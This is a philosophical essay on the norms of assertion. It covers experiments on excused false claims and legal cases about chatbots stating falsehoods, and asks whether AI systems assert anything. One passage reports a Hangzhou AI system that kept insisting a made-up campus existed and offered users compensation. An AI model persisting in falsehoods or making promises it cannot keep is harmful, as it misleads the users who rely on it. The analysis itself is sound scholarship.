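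The same remark would end Junior's excuse in the model, but in real life he might not understand it. The value "neither" represents a person who is not considering a statement, whether or not he could, and Gerken's objection is about a child who could not. The operator also does not account for how the ignorance arose. The man who walked past the notice about artificial snow is sure that he knows there is snow outside, so *Ip* holds of him, but he has no excuse if he should have read the notice. We therefore have to decide whether a person is to blame for his ignorance before we read *Ip* as an excuse.

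### Is the child exempt?

If Junior were exempt, he would not need an excuse. His claim would still be false, but this kind of assessment would not apply to it, so it would be neither secondarily correct nor secondarily incorrect.

Boult objects that adults are training Junior to be a dependable source of information, which would be hard to understand if they thought he was outside the realm of responsibility. Adults often treat children as more mature than they are. They use words that children only partly understand, take them to museums, and punish them without holding them responsible in the way they would an adult. Boult thinks this helps children become responsible adults, and proposes that Junior deserves a "proto-excuse", which implies less responsibility than an excuse and more than an exemption.

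The argument from training works only against a general exemption. A fifteen-year-old can study traffic law before she is old enough to drive. Similarly, Junior's parents can teach him to be careful about what he says before anyone holds him responsible under the knowledge norm. They can already hold him responsible for pulling the cat's tail. A proto-excuse also describes how adults should treat Junior, but does not identify what was good about his assertion. *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction*, which Boult also wrote, does not use proto-excuses and instead lets children earn ordinary excuses by using their abilities.

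A better reason not to exempt Junior is that he is so much like the adult visitor. The same fake fooled them both, and both said what they saw. If we excuse the visitor but exempt Junior, we explain similar mistakes in unrelated ways and group Junior with Jim, whose perception is unreliable, although there is nothing wrong with Junior's eyes.

### Does Gerken's own norm avoid the problem?

Gerken does not need to excuse Junior's remark about the apple. As Gerken and Petersen explain, Gerken's norm requires a speaker to base her assertion on support that is adequate for the conversation, which may be more or less than knowledge requires. A good look at the basket is presumably adequate for casual talk about fruit, so Junior complied. In some contexts, including much scientific testimony, Gerken also requires speakers to be able to state their reasons, but a chat about apples is not one of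 them.

But a child can break this norm blamelessly too. Suppose Junior's cousin, who has a severe nut allergy, asks whether there are nuts in a cake. Junior has eaten a slice without noticing any, so he says, "No nuts." With so much at stake, one slice is not adequate support. Junior is too young to understand this, so he does not deserve blame. He also cannot reasonably believe that his support was adequate, because he lacks the concept of adequate support as well as the concept of knowledge. Gerken therefore needs an account of blamelessness that covers small children, just as defenders of the knowledge norm do.

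## A watch collector's mistaken answer, as judged in experiments

Most of the arguments so far rely on a few philosophers' reactions to a few speakers. Lackey thinks the man who mistakes foam for snow is not open to criticism, Kelp and Simion think he is, and neither side can show that other people share its reaction. The philosopher John Turri put the question to people outside philosophy in *The test of truth* (2013).

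In his story, Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an up-to-date inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. Maria checks the inventory, which lists one. Half the participants then read that the inventory was right, and the other half read that this was one of the rare times it was wrong. Everyone had to say whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch.

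Turri recruited 66 people in the United States. Over 80% of those who read that the inventory was wrong said that Maria should not claim to have the watch, compared with 3% of those who read the other version. Under the justification norm, the two groups should have given similar answers, because Maria has the same evidence in both versions.

Turri then tried to remove the effect by first asking some people whether it was reasonable for Maria to think she had the watch, to draw their attention to her evidence. Even so, 68% of them said that she should not claim to have it. He also varied who was asking Maria. When a neighbour was idly curious, 71% said she should not make the false claim, compared with 65% when an insurance appraiser was valuing the collection and 74% when a federal prosecutor was investigating. The participants do not seem to have been worrying about the consequences of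 a mistake.

In another version, 116 people chose Maria's answer from seven options, ranging from "definitely" having the watch to "definitely" not having it. The most common choice was a plain assertion when the inventory was right, and that she *probably* had the watch when the inventory was wrong. But in the second case, a surprising number of people wanted Maria to contradict her inventory. She would then be lying, like the cat owner who says "I have no pets". The knowledge norm also forbids that answer, so the people who chose it cannot have been applying that norm. They seem to have wanted Maria to say something true, even if she believed it was false.

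### Two meanings of "should"

Those answers point to an ambiguity in the question. Reuter and Brössel (2019), in *No Knowledge Required*, note that "should" can express either an obligation or what would help somebody reach a goal. They illustrate this with the false-belief test. If we ask where the owner of the moved toy *should* look for it, a sensible answer is "in the new place", because she will find it there. But she wouldn't break any rule by looking in the old place. Similarly, Maria wants to tell her guest the truth, and claiming to have the watch would not achieve that.

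Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, tested which meaning people had in mind by repeating Turri's experiment almost word for word. According to the figures in Graham (2023), *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, 180 of 202 people (89%) said that Maria should not claim to have the watch. The researchers then asked these 180 why. Half could choose any number of three reasons, and 91% chose that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, 10% that she would violate the norms of conversation, and 2% that her guest would face bad consequences. The other half had to choose one of two answers. Of these, 64% said that she would fail in her intention even if she broke no rule, and 35% said that she would fail in her intention and also break a rule.

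So most of the people who gave Turri the answer he expected were probably not reporting a rule. But a third of the second group did think Maria would break one, which is too many to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

### Asking what Maria was permitted to say

Reuter and Brössel replaced "should" with "permitted". They also suspected that the line saying the inventory was imperfect made Maria's evidence look weaker than Turri intended, so they removed it for some participants. In all their versions, Maria has already told her guest that she has the watch, relying on an electronic database that is wrong. Reuter and Brössel report 213 participants, although their four groups add up to 224.

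| Question about Maria's false claim | Does Maria know that the database is imperfect? | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should she tell her guest that she has the watch? | Yes | 18.5% | 68.5% |
| Was she permitted to? | Yes | 76.9% | 13.8% |
| Should she tell her guest that she has the watch? | Not mentioned | 62.5% | 35.7% |
| Was she permitted to? | Not mentioned | 87.8% | 8.2% |

The first two rows concern the same false claim. Most people in one group said that Maria should not make it, and most in the other said that she was permitted to. Ordinary speakers thus appear to evaluate an assertion in two ways easily, though Lackey denies that we can. This does not show that they are using DeRose's two grades, since they may be separating the aim of assertion from its rule, as Marsili does.

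Reuter and Brössel also used a story much like the cat owner's. Maria says that there is a Rolex in her safe, where she recently saw it, but a burglar has taken it. Of 44 people, 40 said that she was permitted to say this. In a companion story, she has forgotten that she owns the watch and says that there isn't one in her safe, which is true only because a burglar has taken it. Only 11 of 43 people said that she was permitted to say this, while 21 said that she was not and 11 did not know. This second result also counts against the truth norm, but less heavily than the first, since fewer than half of the participants said that her true answer was not permitted.

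In *The norm of assertion*, Kneer (2018) found a similar pattern using different stories. One closely resembles the case of Jones and his stopped clock. June is at a station when a friend phones and asks her the time, and the platform clock says 5.30. In one version, the clock stopped weeks ago but happens to be right. Of the people asked both whether June knew the time and whether she should say it was 5.30, 38% said she knew and 95% said she should say it. Schechter's view that Jones ought to answer is evidently common. In another version, the clock is wrong and the real time is 4.18. Even then, 65% said June should say it was 5.30, and 85% said it was permitted or appropriate for her to do so. After exclusions, 337 people took part.

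A second experiment, with 350 people, concerned Bob, whose friend Jill has driven an American car for years. Bob does not know that she has replaced it with a German one. In one group, 90% said it would be appropriate for Bob to say that Jill drives an American car, and in another, 65% said that he should say so.

Kneer also tested whether people think sincere belief is enough for an assertion. In one scenario, Carlos tells a woman at an airport that the flight to Paris leaves from gate 24. Among 149 participants, 93% approved of his saying this when he had read it on the departures board. Only 16% approved when he had a hunch, although 85% agreed that he believed it. The belief norm therefore fits these responses poorly, and of the norms Kneer tested, the justification norm fits his results best. Kneer and Marsili report in *The truth about assertion and retraction* that Kneer's later 2021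 comparison of speakers in the United States, Germany and Japan had the same outcome. In all three countries, people tended to approve of false claims, but only when the speaker had good evidence.

Marsili and Wiegmann kept the word "should" but changed the tense, asking what Maria should *have* said after she had answered her guest. They reasoned that once she has spoken, nobody can help her reach her goal, but people can still tell her that she behaved improperly. Of those asked whether she should have told her guest that she had the watch, 82% agreed. Of those asked whether she should *not* have told her guest this, 73% disagreed. Altogether, 155 of 200 people (77.5%) gave an answer that does not fit a factive norm.

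The change of tense does not guarantee that people are thinking about rules, because we also say things like "I should have bet on heads" after a coin has landed. But the 82% cannot have been judging Maria in hindsight, because in hindsight she should have kept quiet about the Rolex. They must have been judging her by the information she had.

That still leaves two explanations of their answers. Maria may have broken no rule, as the justification norm implies, or she may have blamelessly broken a factive rule, as DeRose would say. "Permitted" and "appropriate" have the same difficulty, because a generous person might apply either word to someone she merely excuses. To choose between these explanations, we need to know whether participants thought Maria needed an excuse.

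### The driver with the faulty speedometer

People are reluctant to say that a blameless person broke a rule. John Turri and Peter Blouw showed this in *Excuse Validation*, using cases in which a rule clearly existed. In one case, Doreen is driving home after having her car serviced. The speed limit is 55 miles per hour and her speedometer reads 55, but it is faulty and she is going 60. Of the participants who correctly stated both the limit and her speed, only 45% agreed that it was in any sense incorrect for her to drive that fast.

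The results were similar for four other stories, about baking, farming, chess and assertion. Of 153 participants across all five, 92% said the person should not be criticised, and only about half said the behaviour was in any sense incorrect. Turri and Blouw use the term "excuse validation" for people's tendency to deny that someone broke a rule because they think she had a good excuse.

They suggest that it happens because "She broke the rule" usually sounds like an accusation. Someone who doesn't want to accuse Doreen may therefore say that she didn't break it. If so, people should be more willing to say that a rule was broken when they can also mention the excuse. Turri and Blouw tested this with the baking and assertion stories by offering a choice between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", and 91% chose the first.

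They got a stranger result with Andrew, a ship's technician who sends the wrong signal because his copy of the rule book has a misprint. Of 71 people, 29 said that Andrew did not break the rules and then, on the next screen, that he broke them unintentionally. These answers contradict each other if taken literally, but they make sense if the first meant something like "Don't blame Andrew".

Excuse validation is a problem for anyone who reasons from "Maria did nothing wrong" to "Maria broke no rule". In *The test of truth*, Turri also used it as evidence for a factive norm. He compared Doreen with Robert, who tells his dinner guests that there is a rare silver dollar in his library, unaware that a thief has just taken it. Almost nobody thought that either should be criticised, but 49% thought that Doreen's speed was in some sense incorrect, and 46% thought the same of Robert's statement. Turri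 infers that people were excusing both in the same way, and that Robert must therefore have broken a rule too.

This inference is weak. Only 65 people took part, about thirty for each story, so even a fairly large difference between Doreen and Robert could have gone undetected. "Incorrect" is also a poor choice of word, as Kneer and Marsili point out, because it can simply mean "false". Some people who called Robert's statement incorrect may have meant only that the coin was gone.

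### Did Maria need an excuse?

Marsili and Wiegmann asked the 155 people who had sided with Maria to explain their answer. They could say that she had inadvertently violated the rules of conversation, or that she had not violated them, given that she had the best reasons to believe what she said. Of the 155, 139 (90%) said that she had not violated the rules. If they were behaving like Turri and Blouw's participants, we would expect most to have chosen the first answer.

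The wording of the first answer makes the result less decisive. According to Graham's report, to choose it, some participants would have had to say that Maria should have told her guest about the watch *because* she violated the rules of conversation. Violating a rule is not a reason why someone should have done something, so even participants who thought Maria had an excuse might have avoided this answer.

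In a later experiment with better wording, Marsili and Wiegmann first asked people to choose between saying that Maria should not have told her guest that she had the watch and saying that it was permissible. The 76% who chose "permissible" then picked one of two explanations. Of these, 74% chose the explanation that Maria's responsibility was to answer on the evidence available to her, so she did the right thing. The other 26% chose the explanation that her responsibility was to say the truth, but she was excusable for getting things wrong.

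Across the whole group, about 56% said that Maria's answer was permissible and that she had done the right thing, and about 20% called it permissible but thought she needed an excuse. The remaining 24% said she should not have given it, but when asked a follow-up question, most of them said they were thinking of her aim. So the justification norm describes the most common view, while a substantial minority judged Maria much as DeRose would.

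Kneer and Marsili give two further reasons to doubt that excuse validation explains the results. The first is that about half of Turri and Blouw's participants denied that anyone had done anything incorrect, whereas between three quarters and nine tenths of people in the newer studies approved of the false assertions. The comparison would be fairer if we also knew how many people would say that Doreen was *permitted* to drive at 60, which is a different question from whether she did something incorrect. The second and better reason is that in several experiments a majority said that the speaker *should* make the false claim, as 65% said of June. Excuse validation does not easily explain this, since we may forgive Doreen for speeding but would not normally recommend it.

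Kneer had also asked people directly about blame. In his third experiment, 297 people rated how appropriate it was for Julie to say that there was yoghurt in her fridge, or whether she should say it. They also rated whether the statement was true, whether she knew it, whether she was justified in believing it, and whether anyone could reproach her for saying it. Across four versions of the story, changes in how justified she seemed accounted for changes in whether people approved of her statement, but changes in reproach did not. If people had approved of Julie's false statement merely because they did not blame her, we would expect reproach to matter more.

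### Turri's replies

Turri has defended his use of "should". In *The Distinctive "Should" of Assertability* (2017), he asked 200 people whether Maria should claim to have the watch, and then how false, immoral, irrational, impolite and illegal her claim would be. Falsity ratings predicted the "should" answers better than a combined rating of the other four qualities did. In a second experiment, a boy on a camping trip asks his father whether two loud bangs were gunshots. Only the falsity ratings predicted what people thought the father should say.

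This shows that people weren't thinking mainly about morality, manners or the law. But Turri did not ask them whether Maria would achieve her aim of telling the truth. She fails to achieve it exactly when her claim is false, so ratings of falsity would predict the answers equally well if people were thinking about that aim.

He answered Reuter and Brössel's complaint about his story more successfully. In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2021), he reran his original experiment with 210 people, with and without the line saying that the inventory was imperfect. The line made no difference. With or without it, people's answers depended on whether Maria had the watch: 92.7% said that she should claim to have it when she did, and 18.8% when she did not. The 62.5% in Reuter and Brössel's table probably reflects some other change they made. For example, Maria had already answered in their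 story, and people who were not told that the database was imperfect were told instead that it was malfunctioning "unbeknownst to" her.

Turri then asked another 399 people whether Maria's evidence justified her. When the inventory was wrong, 71% said the evidence justified her in *thinking* that she had the watch, but only 40% said it justified her in *saying* so. When the inventory was right, nearly everyone said the evidence justified her in both. This is awkward for supporters of the justification norm, who assume that two speakers with the same evidence are equally justified. Most philosophers use "justified" that way, but many of Turri's participants evidently did not, at least when judging what Maria said.

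The proportion who thought she was justified in saying it fell from 40% to 10% when people had to choose whether her evidence "actually does" or "only seems to" justify her. That wording is likely to remind people that the inventory misled her, so the 40% figure is more informative.

Turri argues in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion* (2018) that Kneer's experiments had a serious confound, so something other than the difference Kneer wanted to test could explain the results. Turri later wrote that people again favoured a factive norm once he removed the confound.

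Turri also doubts that one counterexample could refute the knowledge norm, because social rules usually tolerate exceptions. He suggests that the norm may be like the duty to give to charity. Someone told "You didn't give to charity this week" can sensibly reply that she gives most weeks. But false assertions do not seem to work that way. If the guest found out that Maria had no Rolex, it would be strange for Maria to reply, "Maybe not, but most of what I tell you is true." She would be more likely to apologise or explain about the inventory.

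### Good assertions and permitted ones

Graham concludes that we use two standards. The best assertions express knowledge, because people usually speak in order to pass knowledge on, but we also permit assertions that meet a lower standard. Maria's claim is therefore permitted, but it is not as good as an assertion can be. Turri defended a view of this kind in 2014, arguing that good assertions require knowledge and permissible ones require only reasonable belief. He gave it up because excuse validation seemed to explain why people tolerate reasonable false assertions. Graham thinks Marsili and Wiegmann's results remove this reason.

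Graham and DeRose both find something right and something wrong with Maria's answer, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. DeRose thinks she blamelessly violated the norm, while Graham thinks she violated nothing and so needs no excuse, although her answer fell short of an ideal. Supporters of the knowledge norm would reply that Graham hasn't explained the evidence from ordinary speech. He answers that this evidence may have little to do with what speakers are permitted to assert. The philosopher Peter van Elswyk has proposed that plain declarative sentences contain a silent "I know", as if we always said "It is raining, I know." That would explain why it sounds contradictory to add "but I don't know that it is", without any rule that speakers must know what they assert.

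Graham specifies that he means the *social* norm, the rule that people accept and enforce on one another. Surveys are a good way to study this norm, but most of the participants were Americans recruited online, and they judged only a handful of invented speakers. People may also enforce a different rule from the one they describe in a questionnaire, so it helps to see how they treat speakers who make mistakes. Kneer and Marsili discuss experiments of this kind by Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), who found that confident speakers kept their reputations when they said something false on good evidence, but lost some credibility when they said something true without such evidence. This fits Weiner's concession that the norm behind lost credibility may require justification rather than truth.

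Williamson's claim is about a *constitutive* rule, one that makes an utterance an assertion in the first place, and surveys are weaker evidence about a rule of this kind. Graham notes that constitutive rules can differ from enforced ones, as in professional basketball, which has rules against contact that referees rarely apply. Someone who polled spectators about which contact is acceptable would learn what players can get away with, not what the rule is. Since assertion has no rule book, Turri treats speakers' judgments as evidence of the rule, as linguists treat them as evidence of grammar. This is reasonable, but someone must then decide whether participants who answer "It was permissible" are describing the rule or excusing a violation of it, and their answers alone do not always make that clear.

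A survey also cannot establish which norm people *ought* to follow. Reuter and Brössel suggest that the right norm may depend on whether listeners can check what they hear. A colleague at a conference can ask for a speaker's reasons and judge them, so it may be enough for the speaker to have good reasons. A patient usually has to take a doctor's word, so it might be better to hold doctors to the knowledge norm, or to require nearly infallible evidence. Even if every patient surveyed said that a doctor was permitted to be wrong on good evidence, a stricter rule might serve them better.

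## An airline's chatbot misstates a refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved passengers, and Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about them. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. This was false. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt paid about $1,630 for flights there and back and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

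If a human agent had given the same answer because of a misprint in her training manual, she would have said something false while reasonably thinking she knew it, like the man who mistook foam for snow. With a chatbot, it is less clear whether there was anyone to excuse.

### The airline's responsibility

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a customer has to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost something as a result. Because falsity and negligence are separate requirements, a company that says something false despite taking reasonable care has not committed negligent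 misrepresentation.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

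Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care. The airline pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, but it did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot or check one against the other. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. If an employee had typed the sentence into a script, the falsehood would have begun as an ordinary human mistake. Rivers would have reasoned the same way in either case, because he was judging whether the airline had taken enough care.

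The legal test of reasonable care also differs from DeRose's secondary correctness, which depends on whether a speaker could reasonably think she knew what she said. Rivers asked what the airline had done to keep its information accurate, which is more like asking whether the man at the window should have read the notice about artificial snow.

### A false accusation without proven fault

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary with a fabricated accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The ABA Journal reports that Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against him in May 2025, finding neither negligence nor "actual malice".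 Because Walters is a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes make things up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the court's answer that if knowing mistakes were possible were enough for negligence, OpenAI would be liable for every mistaken output, however careful it had been. That would be strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Walters also offered no evidence of what a more careful publisher would have done, and he did not challenge an expert who described OpenAI's precautions as industry-leading.

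The accusation was therefore false, but nobody had proved that OpenAI was at fault. That doesn't show the company was blameless. Goldman points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it, so it may always appear to have taken enough care.

The court had two other grounds for its decision. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages, and a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output to state "actual facts". Riehl had seen warnings about errors, knew ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and was using a version whose information predated the lawsuit. He knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

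This last ground, that Riehl had no reason to take ChatGPT's output as a statement of fact, doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT asserted nothing. An assertion normally remains an assertion even when the hearer distrusts it. If a notorious liar tells his landlord that he has paid the rent, he has asserted it even if the landlord doesn't believe him. Moffatt, unlike Riehl, had no reason for distrust, and Rivers found it reasonable to rely on the airline's chatbot. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will keep their legal weight as people come to treat AI outputs as authoritative.

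### Later rulings in Germany, China and Delaware

A court in Munich took a stricter view in May 2026, when it issued a temporary injunction against Google. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, had wrongly linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to a press report quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), the court called the claims "the defendant's own statements" because they appeared in none of the linked sources. Google argued that users could check those sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defence, much as Rivers had rejected Air Canada's.

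The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a result closer to the one in Georgia. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and the system invented a campus. According to Sixth Tone, it kept saying that the campus existed until Liang produced evidence. It then offered to compensate him if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue. Liang sued and lost. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the court considered an AI system neither a legal subject nor able to act as anyone's agent, so its promise of 100,000 yuan did not express the provider's intentions. Song and Wang add that the provider had met its duty of care by using measures common in the industry and warning users about errors.

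In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google to proceed. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams 2026) lists 22 AI outputs that Starbuck describes as fabrications, including accusations of serious crimes. Google did not argue that they were true. For the purposes of its motion, it also assumed that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question.

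Starbuck says he first alerted Google in December 2023, and that its legal department had received two letters from him before the first of the 22 outputs. If so, Google is less like the man who never saw the notice about artificial snow than like someone who read it and carried on regardless. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that a company in this position could be liable even under the standard of knowing or reckless falsehood, if its software regularly produces a specific false claim and the company doesn't take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it.

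### Did the chatbot assert anything?

Responsibility for a sentence on a website does not settle who, if anyone, asserted it. A shop is responsible for a slippery floor, which is not an assertion. DeRose's grades apply only to assertions, so if nobody asserted that passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, the sentence was false but nobody broke the norm of assertion by producing it, and there was no violation to excuse.

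Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means, roughly, that they are supposed to be true or informative. It must also be open to sanction by those it deals with.

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Butlin and Viebahn argue that its outputs have no descriptive function at this stage, because they are only supposed to be likely continuations. Developers then usually train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. If they train it to give answers that are correct or grounded in reliable sources, its outputs may acquire a descriptive function. Butlin and Viebahn think such a model may meet their first requirement but fails the second.

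Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out what sanction involves on this account:

- Those who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do so.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can track how often a chatbot is right, and people's ratings of its answers can shape its behaviour during fine-tuning, so some chatbots may meet the first two conditions. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot, since this would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It also responds to users' assessments, but it does not seem to assert that the room is at the temperature it displays.

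Weiner also connected testimony with lost credibility, but he asked which norm applies to speakers, whereas Butlin and Viebahn ask what can be subject to a norm at all. Their third condition is the most questionable. Listeners want a speaker to make fewer mistakes after a correction, and they would benefit from this whether or not the correction was bad for the speaker. The thermometer does seem to lack something, but it may be the ability to do other things speakers do, like explaining a claim or taking it back.

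Williams and Bayne base their case for chatbot assertion partly on these abilities. Chatbots often defend their claims, give reasons for them and withdraw them when challenged. They also appear to shift between uses of language. We worry about a false sentence in an answer to a factual question but not about the same sentence in a short story, which suggests that we take only the answer as a statement of fact. Finally, chatbots exist in their present form partly because their outputs are informative often enough to be useful.

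Williams and Bayne also take four objections seriously, but think each of them shows only that chatbots have the relevant ability in part.

| What assertion seems to require | Why chatbots may lack it | Williams and Bayne's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding one's words | A system trained only on text has never seen anything red | Blind people partly understand "red", and many leading systems now process images and sound |
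| Being able to believe and intend | Chatbots may have no mental states | Researchers have found internal states that track truth, and altering them made two models treat false statements as true |
| Thinking about the listener's mind | Models reason unreliably about what other people think | Very young children may lack this ability too, and some sensitivity to what the listener needs may be enough |
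| Standing in the right relation to the norms | Losing credibility is not bad for a chatbot | Chatbots mostly behave as the norms require, and some respond to correction |

Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is on the way to asserting something, but she doesn't have all the abilities of an adult speaker. They compare her to a child who is taking a few hesitant steps but is not quite a walker yet.

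Williams and Bayne quote Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, who deny that an assertion can exist in part or to some degree. The toddler's case makes this hard to accept. But even if Williams and Bayne are right about her, they leave the question of grading open. Her answer can be false if she spent the day at home, but that doesn't mean she broke a norm of assertion by giving it.

### Speaking for the airline

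Perhaps Air Canada, rather than the chatbot, asserted the refund rule. Philip Nickel proposed an account of this kind in 2013. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop to buy flour. She speaks the words, but he is the one making the request and is responsible for it. Philosophers call her a proxy and him the principal. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. Because the department has endorsed the system's outputs in advance, it speaks through them.

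Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear principal. For example, nobody at OpenAI had decided to accuse Walters of anything. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If a proxy merely reads out a script, the assertion belongs to someone else. If she can choose her own words, she seems to be making assertions about what the principal thinks, which requires the abilities that chatbots may lack.

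The first objection doesn't apply to the airline's chatbot, since its job was to tell customers about Air Canada's own services. The second is weaker than it seems, because a company can authorise an agent to speak for it without dictating every sentence, and customers then hold the company to what the agent tells them. The agent may be asserting something too, but the company can still assert it through her. So we could reasonably say that Air Canada asserted the false refund rule, although Rivers did not need that conclusion to hold the airline responsible.

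The proxy view gives an odd result for ChatGPT. If OpenAI asserted that Walters had been accused of embezzlement, it asserted something that probably nobody in the company believed or had even considered. It could hardly have thought it knew this, since it had warned users that outputs might be wrong. Its assertion would lack both primary and secondary correctness, even though the court found no negligence. It seems more accurate to say that OpenAI asserted nothing about Walters, and to judge the company on how it built and described its product.

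Fintan Mallory instead offers a fictionalist account, on which people who chat with a chatbot are playing make-believe and treating it as a character who can assert things. The character told Moffatt something false within the game, but nobody actually asserted anything. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. Moffatt's case raises another difficulty, because a customer who spends $1,630 relying on an answer does not seem to be pretending that someone has answered.

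### Cooperation and respect

The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, replies that they do not learn it in the same way. When a person tells us something, we paradigmatically learn it through cooperation, whereas a computer may be more like a reliable clock. His argument runs as follows:

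1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for her listener. She must be disposed to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect, so they cannot speak cooperatively.
3. Making an assertion requires the ability to transmit knowledge as people do in the best cases, and this requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
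4. Present-day language models therefore cannot make assertions.

Almotahari defends the second step by considering what we owe to chatbots. If a man offers to help a stranger at a station, she accepts, and he walks off while she is speaking, he has treated her badly. Almotahari argues that people who receive respect in a joint activity ought to return it. But a user who closes a chatbot's window halfway through an answer owes it no apology. If the chatbot respected her, she would owe it respect in return, so he concludes that it doesn't.

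This inference is doubtful. Suppose a shop assistant tells her customers to walk away as soon as they have heard enough. They owe her no apology for leaving, yet she may care a great deal about giving them correct answers. Almotahari could reply that she has waived a claim that a chatbot never had. But the lack of that claim bears on whether anyone can wrong the chatbot, and that seems separate from whether the chatbot is disposed to get things right for its users.

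Almotahari uses "assertion" for one way of transmitting knowledge, and he accepts that in a looser sense small children assert things without being cooperative speakers. A pluralist could say the same about chatbots and count the chatbot's reply as an assertion in the looser sense. We would still have to decide which norms, if any, apply to assertions of that kind.

### Moore's paradox in twelve models

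If language models do make assertions, we might expect them to grasp what an assertion requires of a speaker. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this with a version of Moore's paradox about belief instead of knowledge: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." They gave 200 such sentences, along with ordinary sentences and outright contradictions, to eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. For each sentence, they asked whether what a speaker called Robin had said made sense.

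The models generally ranked the paradoxical sentences between the ordinary ones and the contradictions, as people do. Rewording the paradoxical sentences did not make them more acceptable. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, their acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points in models that reasoned before answering and 40 points in models that did not. For ordinary sentences, it rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models were evidently responding to whether Robin was asserting something, not just to the form of her words.

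Zheng and colleagues then asked each model how likely Robin was to say each of four things, given a description of her evidence and beliefs, and how likely each of twelve situations was, given what she said. If a model interpreted Robin by considering what a speaker would say, its two sets of answers should match, but most models' answers did not. Of the situations in which they had ruled out Robin saying the paradoxical sentence, reasoning models still rated 27% to 58% as possible when told she had said it, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to 34%.

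The models' written reasoning was consistent with this. When given the sentence without context, the models rejected it in 70% of their reasoning traces by citing a rule, such as Moore's paradox or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. No trace showed a model working out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

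They also found that most models predict that speakers will follow the belief norm. If Robin has good evidence that a skywalk is safe but cannot believe it, the models predict that she will say it is *not* safe. However, the question was what Robin was *likely* to say, and people often say what they believe against the evidence. A model could predict this correctly without classifying it as proper.

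The mismatch between speakers and listeners is better evidence, but it also has limits. The researchers did not ask people the same paired questions, and people's answers might not match either. They note that larger models may behave differently and that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Every question was about Robin, so the study does not show what standard the models apply to their own answers to customers.

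### Which grades apply?

The verdict on the refund rule depends on who, if anyone, asserted it. The table assumes a factive norm.

| Who asserted the refund rule? | Primary correctness | Secondary correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, as Butlin and Viebahn's and Almotahari's arguments imply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Air Canada, through its chatbot | No | No, since its own webpage gave the correct rule |
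| The chatbot, as an exempt speaker | No | Does not apply |
| The chatbot, as a speaker open to both grades | No | Depends on whether it could reasonably take itself to comply |

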